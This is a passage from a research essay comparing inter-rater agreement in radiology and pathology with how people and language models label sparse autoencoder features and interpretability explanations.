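Kappa differs greatly between fractures and "Pleural Other", although both are rare and the prevalence paradox should lower kappa for both. A fracture interrupts the visible edge of a bone. "Pleural Other" covers several changes to the lining of the lung, including thickening, scarring and calcification, which radiologists tend to name separately. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions caused more of the disagreement than rarity did.

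The comparison supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because the findings also differ in how easy they are to see. Some disagreement may also come from converting speech into labels, since a radiologist who noticed a minor finding but did not mention it would count as having missed it. A more direct test would be to divide "Pleural Other" into its parts, define each one, and have radiologists reread the same images.

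Experience made less difference than the choice of finding. Kappa rose from 0.68 among second-year trainees to 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists.

*CheXthought* also found that readers who agreed with one another did not always agree with the original hospital reports. Radiologists agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax (kappa 0.92), but their interpretations mentioned it in only 55.4% of the cases in which the original report did. Fully qualified radiologists agreed with one another more than any other group but matched the original reports least often, at 61.4%. Each original report came from a single radiologist and could be wrong, but the new readers' high agreement does not establish that they were right.

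### Shared criteria and training

Shared criteria may reduce disagreement among pathologists. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares earlier studies of borderline breast lesions. In one, five pathologists did not reach unanimous agreement on any slide. In another, six pathologists first received standard criteria and instruction, and all six agreed on 58% of the slides. The difference is more notable because full agreement is harder for six people to reach than for five. But the studies used different slides and different pathologists, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference.

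Testing the same people before and after training gives better evidence. Gomes and colleagues describe a study by Haupt and others in which trainee pathologists' kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.60 after a tutorial on flat epithelial atypia, another borderline breast condition. The tutorial might have less effect on experienced pathologists, who have less to learn. In the Gleason study by Lane and colleagues, general pathologists who had learned the system at a meeting or course agreed better, although those who chose to attend may already have been more interested or skilled.

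Most of the disagreement can also remain despite written criteria. In *Diagnostic Agreement for High-Grade Urothelial Cell Carcinoma in Atypical Urine Cytology*, Wang, Hang and colleagues (2020) asked 137 specialists in Taiwan to judge cells from ten urine samples using a recently standardized system, on which the national cytology society had already run courses. The kappa for the four possible diagnoses was only 0.182. The researchers had chosen atypical cases and supplied just two photographs of each, so agreement in ordinary work is probably higher.

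The specialists also judged the four criteria behind the diagnosis. They agreed most about the size of the cell's nucleus relative to the rest of the cell (kappa 0.386), which is the only one of the four that is a measurable quantity. Kappas for the others, such as how irregular the edge of the nucleus looks, ranged from 0.128 to 0.239. This suggests asking feature raters for something they can count, such as how many of 20 examples fit a label, before asking for an overall verdict.

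People can agree on a wrong answer. For one cell, software measured a ratio of 0.39, so the correct answer was "below 0.5", but about 80% of the specialists chose 0.5 to 0.7 and only 15% chose the correct range.

### Merging categories

If people cannot tell two categories apart, researchers can combine them. Elverici and colleagues found kappas between 0.22 and 0.34 for the three subdivisions of BI-RADS category 4, which covers suspicious lesions, but 0.47 for the category as a whole. Agreement about the edges of a lesion was 0.33 when radiologists chose from five descriptions. An earlier study with two descriptions reported 0.67, though with different radiologists and lesions. *Interobserver reproducibility in the diagnosis of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia* likewise concluded that its results supported merging the two higher grades of a precancerous prostate condition.

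Merging categories can also raise raw agreement without showing any additional skill. Zaakouk and colleagues found the highest agreement when they reduced the HER2 scale to 0 against everything else. At least 12 of the 16 experts then agreed on 86% of the tumors. But only 17% of all scores were 0, and if 16 people had each given a 0 at random 17% of the time, at least 12 would have agreed on 88% of the tumors. The 86% figure is therefore no evidence that the experts were doing more than guessing, although they were, since most of them chose 0 for the same seven tumors.

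Combining the 1+ and 2+ scores looks more useful. At least 12 experts then agreed on 84% of the tumors, compared with about 55% if they had scored at random with the same frequencies. Kappa also improved.

Which categories to merge depends on the decision they support. Merging 1+ and 2+ loses little useful information if patients in both groups can receive the same drug, but merging 0 and 1+ would remove the distinction that determines who may receive it, even if agreement improved.

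### Second readings and consensus panels

Second readings help most when people know which of their judgments are doubtful, and the B-Path pathologists could partly tell. They wanted a second opinion on 36% of their diagnoses. Those diagnoses matched the reference 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the rest. Rereading only the doubtful cases would have covered about half of the diagnoses that differed from the reference. The study did not allow second opinions, so it does not show how many of these a second pathologist would have corrected. Feature raters could flag their doubtful labels with almost no extra effort.

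Zaakouk and colleagues asked the 16 experts to score the five most disputed tumors again, and agreement improved for four of them. Some improvement was likely even if the experts had learned nothing, because the researchers had picked these tumors for their unusually low agreement, which would tend to rise by chance the second time. For one tumor, the most common score changed from 0 to 1+ between the rounds, which would have put the patient in a different treatment group.

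Discussing disagreements lets a panel use evidence that a majority vote would ignore. All three B-Path experts initially agreed on 180 of the 240 biopsies. In one of the remaining 60, only one expert noticed a tiny area of invasive cancer. A majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis, but the panel confirmed the cancer when it met.

Discussion does not guarantee a correct answer either. The B-Path researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than those of the 115 pathologists. To check how much the results depended on the panel, they substituted the participants' most common diagnosis in the 17 cases where the experts had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from it. The results changed little.

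### Showing raters an AI suggestion

Raters who all see the same suggestion may move toward it and therefore toward one another. *iSight*, by Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), tested this with eight pathologists and an AI system that describes how strongly, how widely and where a stain appears in tissue. The pathologists first judged each image alone, then saw the system's answer and could revise theirs. For 100 of the images, the researchers had reference labels:

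| Judgment | Pathologists alone | After the suggestion | AI system | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the stain | 68% correct | 70% | 79% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Intensity | 57% | 60% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Quantity | 52% | 56% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Both accuracy and agreement improved, but the pathologists remained less accurate than the system. They usually kept their original answer when it differed from the system's suggestion. Eight pathologists each judged location in 100 images, and they changed 79 of these 800 judgments. If every change had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have risen by about ten percentage points instead of two. Many changes must therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one or one wrong answer with another.

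Leiby and colleagues did not include a control group that looked at the images a second time without seeing a suggestion, so some of the changes may have come from the second look. On another 100 images, kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.76, but these images had no reference labels, so we can't tell whether accuracy also rose.

A simple model shows how agreement between raters can change without a matching change in accuracy. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both then see the same suggestion, and each rater who disagrees with it switches half the time.

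| | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestion | 80% | 68% |
| After a suggestion that is right 90% of the time | 85% | 79% |
| After a suggestion that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 76% |
| After a suggestion that is right 70% of the time | 75% | 73% |

Agreement rises in all three cases, even when the suggestion makes the raters less accurate, because they then share some of its mistakes. The last column alone would therefore make every suggestion look helpful.

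*An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which six experienced radiologists in Vietnam read 400 chest X-rays with and without suggestions from an AI system. With the suggestions, average agreement among the radiologists rose by 1.5%, and average agreement between each radiologist and the system rose by 3.3%. The radiologists may well have become more accurate, since the system had performed well on other images. But the researchers set no reference diagnoses for these images, so the study can't rule out that the radiologists agreed more because they adopted some of the system's errors.

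Researchers who show feature raters a machine-written label face the same difficulty, which is another reason to record people's own interpretations first.

### How far the comparison extends to network features

The medical studies give good reason to expect that people will agree more about some features than others. A feature that fires only on quotation marks resembles an obvious pneumothorax, and people should agree about it readily. They should agree less about a feature that fires on both hazards and photographic exposure, which resembles a slide near the boundary of atypia. One kappa for a whole SAE would average over both kinds of feature, as B-Path's 75.3% averages over invasive cancer and atypia. People judging features will probably also differ in strictness, since experienced doctors do even when they see the same images and use the same scale.

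The agreement figures apply less well to neural network features, because most of these doctors chose from a short list of categories, whereas a person naming a feature can write anything. Radiologists' descriptions of images also vary when they speak freely. In *CheXthought*, the average similarity between two people's accounts of the same X-ray was only 0.35 on a version of BERTScore adapted to medical language, even though kappas were high for several findings. Pathologists who judge SAE features also lack standard categories, although they have the relevant training.

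Doctors also have more training than crowdworkers and often spend more time on each judgment. The radiologists in *CheXthought* had completed at least their first year of training after medical school, and spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each interpretation. The crowdworkers who described neurons for MILANNOTATIONS typically spent about 30 seconds. Low agreement among crowdworkers does not show that trained people with more time would disagree as much.

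Medical researchers can sometimes check judgments against what later happens to the patient, which can identify the more accurate doctors in a way that a study of agreement cannot. OBG Management (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms from women with possible symptoms of breast cancer. The radiologists detected between 27% and 100% of the cancers, with a median of 79%, and raised false alarms for up to 16% of the women without cancer. Detection rates varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false alarm rates. Differences in strictness alone would not explain this, because a stricter radiologist would miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms. Some radiologists therefore seem to have been better at finding cancer, although chance could explain part of the range if some saw few cases.

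Researchers have no patient outcome to check a feature label against, but they can run experiments that a pathologist cannot, such as testing the "coffee" feature with a sentence about a funeral. For most borderline biopsies, a panel's opinion is the best available reference. Feature researchers therefore have less reason than pathologists to treat a consensus as the truth.

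## Pathologists labeling what a network has learned

If a pathologist can't tell what a network feature represents, the feature may be unclear, or it may correspond to a kind of tissue that pathologists also disagree about in ordinary images. Researchers can distinguish these cases by having the same pathologists label ordinary images with the same categories. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) did this with four pathologists.

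### Drawing a network's representations

Gustav and colleagues studied UNI, an existing vision network pretrained on images of stained tissue. They left it unchanged and trained linear classifiers on its output. One sorts small patches of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle, mucus and tumor. Three others sort patches into five, eight or eleven types of cancer. The tissue classifier labeled 92% of patches correctly, so UNI's activations contain the information that separates the classes.

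The pathologists judged two kinds of generated image. One kind, the class visualization, starts as a random image, which software changes over 8,192 steps to maximize the classifier's score for one class. Because the classifier is linear, the score measures how far the activations extend in one direction. A class visualization therefore depicts a single direction, although that direction came from training on labeled tissue.

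An activation atlas covers a whole layer. The researchers recorded the activations of every training patch at the 14th of UNI's 24 layers and used an algorithm called t-SNE to arrange the patches on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average *f*\*, software then searched for an image *x* that minimizes

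‖*f*(*x*) − *f*\*‖²,

where *f*(*x*) stands for the activations that the image produces. The tissue atlas has a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the cancer atlases have grids of 20 by 20. Each tile shows a typical combination of activations rather than one feature, and its cell may contain patches from several classes.

The four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labeled real patches, class visualizations and atlas tiles in random order, without seeing the reference labels. They chose one class for each image or marked it as uncertain. For some analyses of the cancer images, the researchers merged the adenocarcinomas, which are cancers of gland-forming tissue, into one category.

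| What the pathologists labeled | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue patches | 9 | 0.75 |
| Class visualizations of tissue | 9 | 0.31 |
| Atlas tiles, tissue | 9 | 0.58 |
| Atlas tiles, five cancers | 5 | 0.59 |
| Atlas tiles, five cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.82 |
| Atlas tiles, eight cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.30 |
| Atlas tiles, eleven cancers | 11 | 0.11 |
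| Atlas tiles, eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 7 | 0.37 |

### What the real images reveal

Pathologists usually agree about these nine tissues when they label real patches, where agreement was 0.75. Without that baseline, the 0.31 for class visualizations would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that pathologists often disagree about the tissues themselves.

To gauge the size of the drop, suppose each pathologist independently recognizes the tissue in an image with probability *c* and otherwise guesses. Two pathologists then agree beyond chance only when both recognize it, so kappa is *c*². Under this model, the observed kappas imply that a pathologist recognized the tissue in about 87% of real patches but only 56% of class visualizations. Unclear categories would explain the 13% of real patches that went unrecognized. Recognition was a further 31 percentage points lower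 for the generated images.

In the March preprint, Gustav and colleagues concluded that ambiguity in the network's representations reflected the complexity of the tissue "rather than visualization artifacts". But the same four people, using the same nine categories, agreed far less on class visualizations than on tissue, which is strong evidence against extending that conclusion to class visualizations.

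The images themselves also seem to have been a problem. The pathologists could clearly identify muscle in real patches, but they often disagreed about whether class visualizations showed muscle or the connective tissue around a tumor. The journal version, *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), warns that the colors in these images don't correspond to real stains and may partly be artifacts. Agreement was much higher for atlas tiles of the same nine tissues. The software makes a tile by imitating activations from real patches, whereas it makes a class visualization by pushing one score as high as it can.

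The preprint's conclusion was mainly about atlases, and it is more plausible for them. The drop was only from 0.75 on real patches to 0.58 on atlas tiles, and part of it could come from tiles that mix two tissues and have no single correct label.

Besides artifacts, unfamiliarity could explain the drop. Pathologists train on stained tissue and may find a new kind of image harder to read even if it contains the right information. *Stimulated Raman Spectroscopy for Intraoperative Glioblastoma Diagnosis* compared stained brain tumor tissue with images from a laser-based method. For common features such as crowded cells, examiners generally agreed more about the stained tissue. Practice might therefore raise agreement about class visualizations. Another possibility is that the classifier relies on patterns that pathologists don't use, in which case even a perfect picture would confuse them.

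The real-image baseline can't separate these explanations, but it could help to show pathologists the real patches that score highest for each class, or the ones that fall in each atlas cell. If agreement returned to about 0.75, the generated images would be the likely problem. Borowski and colleagues found that real photographs helped people predict a network's activations more than synthetic images did, so some improvement seems likely.

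The journal version makes a weaker claim, that how separate the classes look in the atlases varies with the difficulty of the pathology. It also reports 42 comparisons, covering tissues and cancers, and in all of them accuracy or agreement was higher for real patches than for class visualizations. These tests resampled images but not pathologists, so they show that the gap is real for these four pathologists but not whether it holds for others. The article credits five co-authors with interpreting the visualizations, so the raters may have been more familiar with them than most pathologists are.

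### How finer categories affect the atlases

The preprint's abstract contrasts a kappa of 0.82 for coarse cancer groups with 0.11 for subclasses, but these figures come from different atlases, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of finer categories. Within the five-cancer atlas, kappa falls from 0.82 to 0.59 when the adenocarcinomas are treated as separate categories, and within the eleven-cancer atlas it falls from 0.37 to 0.11.

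The drop in the five-cancer atlas may have little to do with the network, because the atlas's only adenocarcinomas, those of the colon and the rectum, look much alike under a microscope. If each of the five cancers made up a fifth of the labels, and pathologists who recognized a colorectal cancer guessed which of the two it was, kappa would fall from 0.82 to about 0.61, close to the observed 0.59.

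Other evidence that tissue matters comes from the two atlases with four merged categories. Kappa was 0.82 when the categories were adenocarcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, but only 0.30 when they were adenocarcinoma, squamous lung cancer and two kidney cancers. The number of categories can't explain this difference, though adenocarcinomas probably make up more of the second atlas, which would lower kappa somewhat. Gustav and colleagues compared real and generated images only for the nine tissues and the eleven cancers, so the eight-cancer atlas has no baseline for how much pathologists would disagree about real patches from the same categories.

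The kappa of 0.11 is also less certain than the others. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly equal when the data are complete, but alpha for the same labels was 0.24. The kappa calculation excluded any tile that a pathologist had marked as uncertain, and according to the journal version, one of the subclass kappas is based on fewer than half of the tiles. Agreement was low by either measure, but 0.11 may understate it.

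### Agreement on the patterns behind a grade

Researchers can also fix the meaning of a network's internal units in advance. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes GleasonXAI, a network trained to mark the tissue patterns behind a grade and then derive the grade from them. The terms for these patterns come from pathologists, so disagreement among pathologists limits how precisely anyone can judge whether the network is right.

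The training data consist of 1,015 cores, which are small round tissue samples. Panels of three pathologists outlined regions in each core and explained each region's Gleason pattern, which runs from 3 to 5 with increasing severity. Mittmann and colleagues grouped these detailed explanations under nine broader terms. Pattern 4, for example, includes cribriform glands, in which a sheet of tumor cells contains several holes, and poorly formed or fused glands.

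| Level of detail | Range of Fleiss' kappa across panels and labels | All three agree on a pixel | Exactly two agree | No two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 0.23 to 1.00 | 61.3% | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Nine broader terms | −0.05 to 0.86 | 45.4% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Detailed descriptions | −0.22 to 0.85 | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |

The kappas measure agreement on whether a label appears anywhere in a core, while the percentages measure agreement on which pixels it covers. Two pathologists who both see cribriform glands may still outline them differently. The percentages also include agreement that tissue is benign, and they don't correct for chance.

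Agreement falls as the labels become more detailed, but the size of the drop is partly due to the study's design. The pathologists received a suggested Gleason pattern and a marked region for each image before choosing their explanations. They could reject the pattern, but seeing it probably raised their agreement about patterns more than their agreement about explanations. In the 2001 study by Allsbrook and colleagues, general pathologists in Georgia graded prostate biopsies without such help and had a kappa of only 0.435.

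Pathologists' agreement also varies greatly between terms at the same level of detail. The average kappa across panels was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. Overall kappa was only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. Single cells were one of the rarest categories, which may have lowered their kappa, but compressed glands were not among the rarest.

### Training on vote shares

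A majority vote would give each pixel one label but discard much of what the pathologists said. Suppose one pathologist calls a region cribriform, another calls it poorly formed glands, and the third leaves it as benign. No label has a majority, so training on majority votes would skip the region, even though two of the three placed it in pattern 4.

Mittmann and colleagues kept the votes as shares instead. In this example, each of the three labels gets one third, so the two pattern 4 terms together give that pattern two thirds. Such cases seem to have been common. In about 65% of the pixels without a majority, one pathologist left the tissue as benign, and the other two usually chose different terms for the same Gleason pattern.

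In one comparison, the researchers trained networks on the nine terms with a standard loss function, using either the pathologists' vote shares or their majority votes as labels. They then measured how well the predicted areas for each Gleason pattern overlapped with the pathologists' areas. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, networks trained on vote shares scored 0.625 and those trained on majority votes scored 0.168. When the researchers trained networks directly on Gleason patterns, about which the pathologists mostly agreed, the two methods performed about equally well.

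In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used the same votes to name SAE latents. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on a newer version of UNI, using 4,048 slides of prostate biopsies. They then continued training it on 812 of the GleasonXAI cores, which they divided into squares about 32 micrometers wide. In this stage, they also trained the latents to predict, for each square, what share of the three pathologists had marked each of the nine terms.

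If the share is *v* and the prediction is *p*, the penalty is

−*v* log *p* − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *p*).

For a single square, this is smallest when *p* equals *v*. For many squares that look alike, the best prediction is their average share.

Suppose 20% of pathologists would see comedonecrosis, a patch of dead cells inside a group of tumor cells, in a certain kind of tissue. Across many three-person panels, an average of 20% of votes would be for comedonecrosis, but only about 10% of panels would have a majority for it. Training on majority votes would therefore cut the minority opinion's share of the labels roughly in half. If only 10% of pathologists would see comedonecrosis, about 3% of panels would have a majority for it.

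Vote shares don't show why pathologists disagree. A share of one third could mean that one panel member noticed something the others missed, as happened with the tiny invasive cancer in B-Path. It could also mean that this person made a mistake or applies the term more loosely than the others.

### The 69 named latents

Each term had an adjustable gate for every latent, and a penalty pushed the gates toward closing. A latent received a term as its name if the gate was still mostly open after training. The researchers set aside three terms (compressed glands, single cells and glomeruloid glands) because at least two pathologists had marked them in too few places. With the other six terms, 69 latents received names, some more than one.

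Zafeiriou and colleagues added up the activations of the latents for each term to map where the pattern occurs. They tested each map on cores whose pathologists had not helped name the latents. A map's accuracy is the probability that it scores a random square with the pattern higher than a random square without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Latents | Accuracy of the map | Latents most strongly associated with their own term |
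|---|---|---|---|
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 3 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 10 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 1 |

The last column shows that some names fit a group of latents better than they fit its individual members. The map for solid groups is very accurate, but only three of its 12 latents are associated more strongly with solid groups than with any other term. Most of the 12 also belong to the set for cords, which tend to occur in the same tissue as solid groups. A researcher who looked at one of these latents alone could easily be misled by its name.

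The maps are fairly stable. Across seven training runs, three of which started from separately trained SAEs, accuracy changed by less than 0.01 for every map except the one for comedonecrosis. Paulo and Belrose found that many individual latents do not recur when researchers retrain an SAE, so a name for a group of latents may be more reproducible than a name for a single one.

For the accuracy test, the researchers did use majority voting, counting a pattern as present only where at least two of the three pathologists had marked it. A map that correctly reproduced a minority opinion would get no credit.

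In *Finding Holes*, nine pathologists judged whether 88 prostate slides contained cribriform glands. The pathologists' average kappas with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. Rarity doesn't explain the low values, since a lead pathologist had found the glands in 43 of the slides. Because the pathologists disagreed, no cribriform latent could match all of them, however well it tracked the tissue.

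Zafeiriou and colleagues have good evidence that the grading network uses the named latents. Removing the latents for pattern 3 eliminated 98% of the network's pattern 3 predictions, and removing those for pattern 5 eliminated 90% of its pattern 5 predictions. The figure for pattern 4 was only 49%, so the network also relies on unnamed latents for much of its detection of that pattern. In a smaller comparison, removing random sets of similarly active latents had much weaker effects.

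However, no pathologist looked at a latent and said what it represents. The names come from tissue labels, so they do not show whether pathologists would agree about the latents. A latent named "cribriform" might respond to any sheet of cells with holes in it, and a pathologist who saw its activating examples might notice this. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform map had an accuracy of 0.849 over all test patches but 0.789 in separating cribriform glands from other forms of pattern 4.

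### Other medical SAE studies

Studies in which several clinicians independently label the same SAE latents are hard to find. Medical researchers more often rely on labels or text that already exist. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) matched latents to existing labels for breast findings. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to name each latent from the radiology reports for the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each latent represents a single concept.

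According to *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), pathologists have interpreted latents directly to audit and steer a tissue model called Virchow2. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues note in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) that latents from pathology models have no labels until a pathologist supplies them. Their method avoids this step by describing images with a fixed list of 989 terms, and one pathologist reviewed a sample of the resulting explanations.

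The 69 named latents would be practical for measuring agreement between clinicians. Several pathologists could each view real tissue that activates a latent, including both strong and weak examples, and choose among the nine GleasonXAI terms before seeing the latent's name. They could also label ordinary patches with the same terms. If they agreed about cribriform patches but not about the activating examples of a "cribriform" latent, the problem would be the latent or its name. If they disagreed equally about both, the term would need a clearer definition.

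## Human judgments compared with automated ones

People cannot read dashboards for millions of latents, so researchers often have one language model explain the latents and another score the explanations, a method called automated interpretability. Researchers use these scores in place of human judgments, but only a few studies have compared the two directly.

### How a language model writes and scores an explanation

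Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and collected 32-token passages in which each latent was active. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 of these passages, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and wrote a short explanation. A million explanations produced this way would cost about $200.

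The choice of example passages can change the explanation. The model explained one latent as the concept of a buffer when it was given only the strongest examples. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation, its explanation also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored higher. For another latent, the model identified the theme of food and leftovers only when it was given the strongest examples.

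A second model, the scorer, then uses the explanation to make predictions about other passages. These are the main methods, with the costs that Paulo and colleagues estimated for a Llama 70B scorer:

| Method | What the scorer predicts | Score | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature activates on each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations | $3,600 to $18,700 |
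| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | Accuracy | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | Accuracy | $676 |

The same explanation can score well on one method and poorly on another. One explanation described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer accepted marked words such as "is" as matches. It scored only 0.43 on detection because the explanation didn't help the scorer tell which passages would activate the latent.

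Human judgments are still useful even though all three methods compare predictions with the network's real activations, because a score also depends on how well the scorer can apply the explanation. A model might be able to use the label "base64 that encodes ordinary text" when most people could not, and the score would then overstate how much the label helps a human reader. People can also do better than a model, as they did against Claude on most latents in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, although human and Claude scores correlated at 0.83.

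### Early comparisons with people

Bills and colleagues asked people to rank several explanations of the same neuron. They tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart. This supports using simulation to choose between explanations of one neuron, but is weaker support for using it to decide which of two neurons is more interpretable. Explanations written by people also scored poorly in absolute terms, so a low score does not mean a person's explanation would have scored much higher.

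Paulo and colleagues compared human and automated scores across features. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a description of the tokens' activation. The researchers averaged the ratings for each feature over at least five passages, then calculated rank correlations with the automated scores. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Correlations were much lower for two methods that use less compute. One tests whether the explanation helps a model predict the text (0.34), and the other compares embeddings of the explanation and the passage (0.32).

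With 81 features, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so fuzzing's lead could be due to chance. The wording of the scale may also have favored fuzzing, since the top answer is about tokens rather than whole passages.

The published comparison doesn't report how many raters there were or how well they agreed with one another. The correlation of 0.69 could therefore mean that fuzzing misses something people care about, or that the human ratings were too noisy for any score to match them closely.

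### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much noise lowers a correlation. Let *R*ₕ be the reliability of the human ratings and *R*ₛ the reliability of the automated scores, each measured as an intraclass correlation. If their errors are independent, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*ₕ*R*ₛ).

Suppose the averaged human ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the fuzzing scores have a reliability of 0.90. The square root of their product is 0.79, which is the highest correlation we should expect even if people and fuzzing measure exactly the same thing. Dividing the observed 0.69 by 0.79 gives a corrected correlation of 0.87, so most of the apparent disagreement would be noise.

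The formula also sets a minimum for both reliabilities. Neither can exceed 1, so a correlation of 0.69 implies that each is at least 0.69², or about 0.48, unless the correlation was high by chance.

Researchers can make human ratings more reliable by averaging the ratings of several people. If one rater has a reliability of *R*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). For example, the average of three raters with a reliability of 0.44 each would have a reliability of 0.70.

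The correction can mislead if the errors are not independent. Suppose people and the scorer judge the same ten passages, and these happen to make a poor explanation look good. Both scores rise, which inflates the observed correlation, and dividing by the square root inflates it further. I would therefore also report the uncorrected correlation and how each reliability was estimated.

### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

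*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports agreement between people. It studies gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The paper's explanations describe when the router chooses an expert. They are harder to apply than most labels for single latents, because an expert may handle several unrelated things. For example, one explanation covers words for injuries, technical writing, electronic components and the endings of brand names.

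The study used 150 examples, six for each of 25 experts. Two people and a language model separately judged whether the highlighted tokens in each example matched the explanation.

| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.807 ± 0.070 | 0.857 ± 0.050 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.487 ± 0.165 | 0.602 ± 0.150 |

It may seem odd that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, but this is what one would expect if the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose each example has a right answer, each person is wrong with probability *e*, and everyone errs independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

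(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.807,

which gives an error rate of about 11% for each person. If the model is wrong with probability *m*, then

(1 − *e*)(1 − *m*) + *em* = 0.857,

which gives an error rate of about 4.4% for the model. A disagreement between two people can come from either person's mistakes, and replacing one person with a more accurate model removes some of them. Under these assumptions, even a perfect model would agree with each person only 89% of the time.

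If the model and the people share a bias, the same figures can have the opposite meaning. Suppose 44% of the examples contain a misleading cue, such as a word from the explanation used in another sense. The cue always misleads the model and misleads each person 67% of the time, and there are no other errors. Two people would again agree on 80.7% of the examples, and a person and the model on 85.7%. But the model would now be wrong on 44% of the examples and each person on only 30%.

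That case is extreme, especially since the scorer's instructions warned against superficial matches. But a milder shared error is almost certain, because the people and models all read the same machine-written explanations. If an explanation is wrong about the router, those who apply it correctly will all make the same wrong prediction.

The paper's main evaluation indicates how common this is. On average, the scorer identified about 64% of the passages in which the router had chosen the expert, and about 47% of the passages it picked were correct. Each expert had 15 passages that the router had chosen it for and 85 others, so roughly 16% of the scorer's predictions about the router were wrong. The 4.4% can therefore estimate only how often the model misapplies an explanation. Lasy and colleagues knew which experts the router had chosen, so they could have scored the people and the model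 against those choices, but they published only the agreement figures.

The sample is also small. The ± figures are standard deviations from repeated resampling, and the difference of 0.115 between the kappas is smaller than either standard deviation. Lasy and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that the scorer is a practical and reliable proxy for human judgment. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out that the model agrees with people somewhat less than people agree with each other.

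### High agreement with a lower correlation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, compared three people with GPT-5-mini on 30 latents. Each person read a latent's activating examples, wrote an explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. The language models did the same. The agreement figures therefore cover both writing and applying an explanation, whereas the people in the study by Lasy and colleagues only applied one.

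| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions matching the model | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation between scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The match rate is calculated from 450 separate predictions, while the correlation is calculated from 30 scores, one per latent. The correlation depends on whether the same latents were easy or hard to predict for both a person and the model.

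The percentages imply that the three people differed from the model on only 10, 15 and 11 predictions. But the latents' scores probably didn't vary much either, because the average automated score was about 0.92 for most of the SAEs in the paper. A latent with 14 of 15 predictions correct scores 0.93, and one with 13 scores 0.87, so one different answer can change a latent's rank.

If 12 mismatches fall on 12 different latents, half in each direction, the expected correlation depends on how much the latents' scores vary. It is about 0.75 if the scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and 0.98 if the standard deviation is 20 points. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore compatible with a model that answers almost exactly as people do. It does mean, however, that a score from 15 passages is a poor way to rank latents that are nearly all easy to predict.

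Jin and colleagues did not report how well the three people agreed with one another, but each person's match rate with the model limits what that agreement could be. If all three judged the same passages, annotators 1 and 2 differed on 5 to 25 predictions, so they agreed on between 94.4% and 98.9%. The model might agree with people slightly more or less than they agree with each other. For the latents' scores, the published correlations set almost no limit, allowing a correlation between annotators 1 and 2 anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.99.

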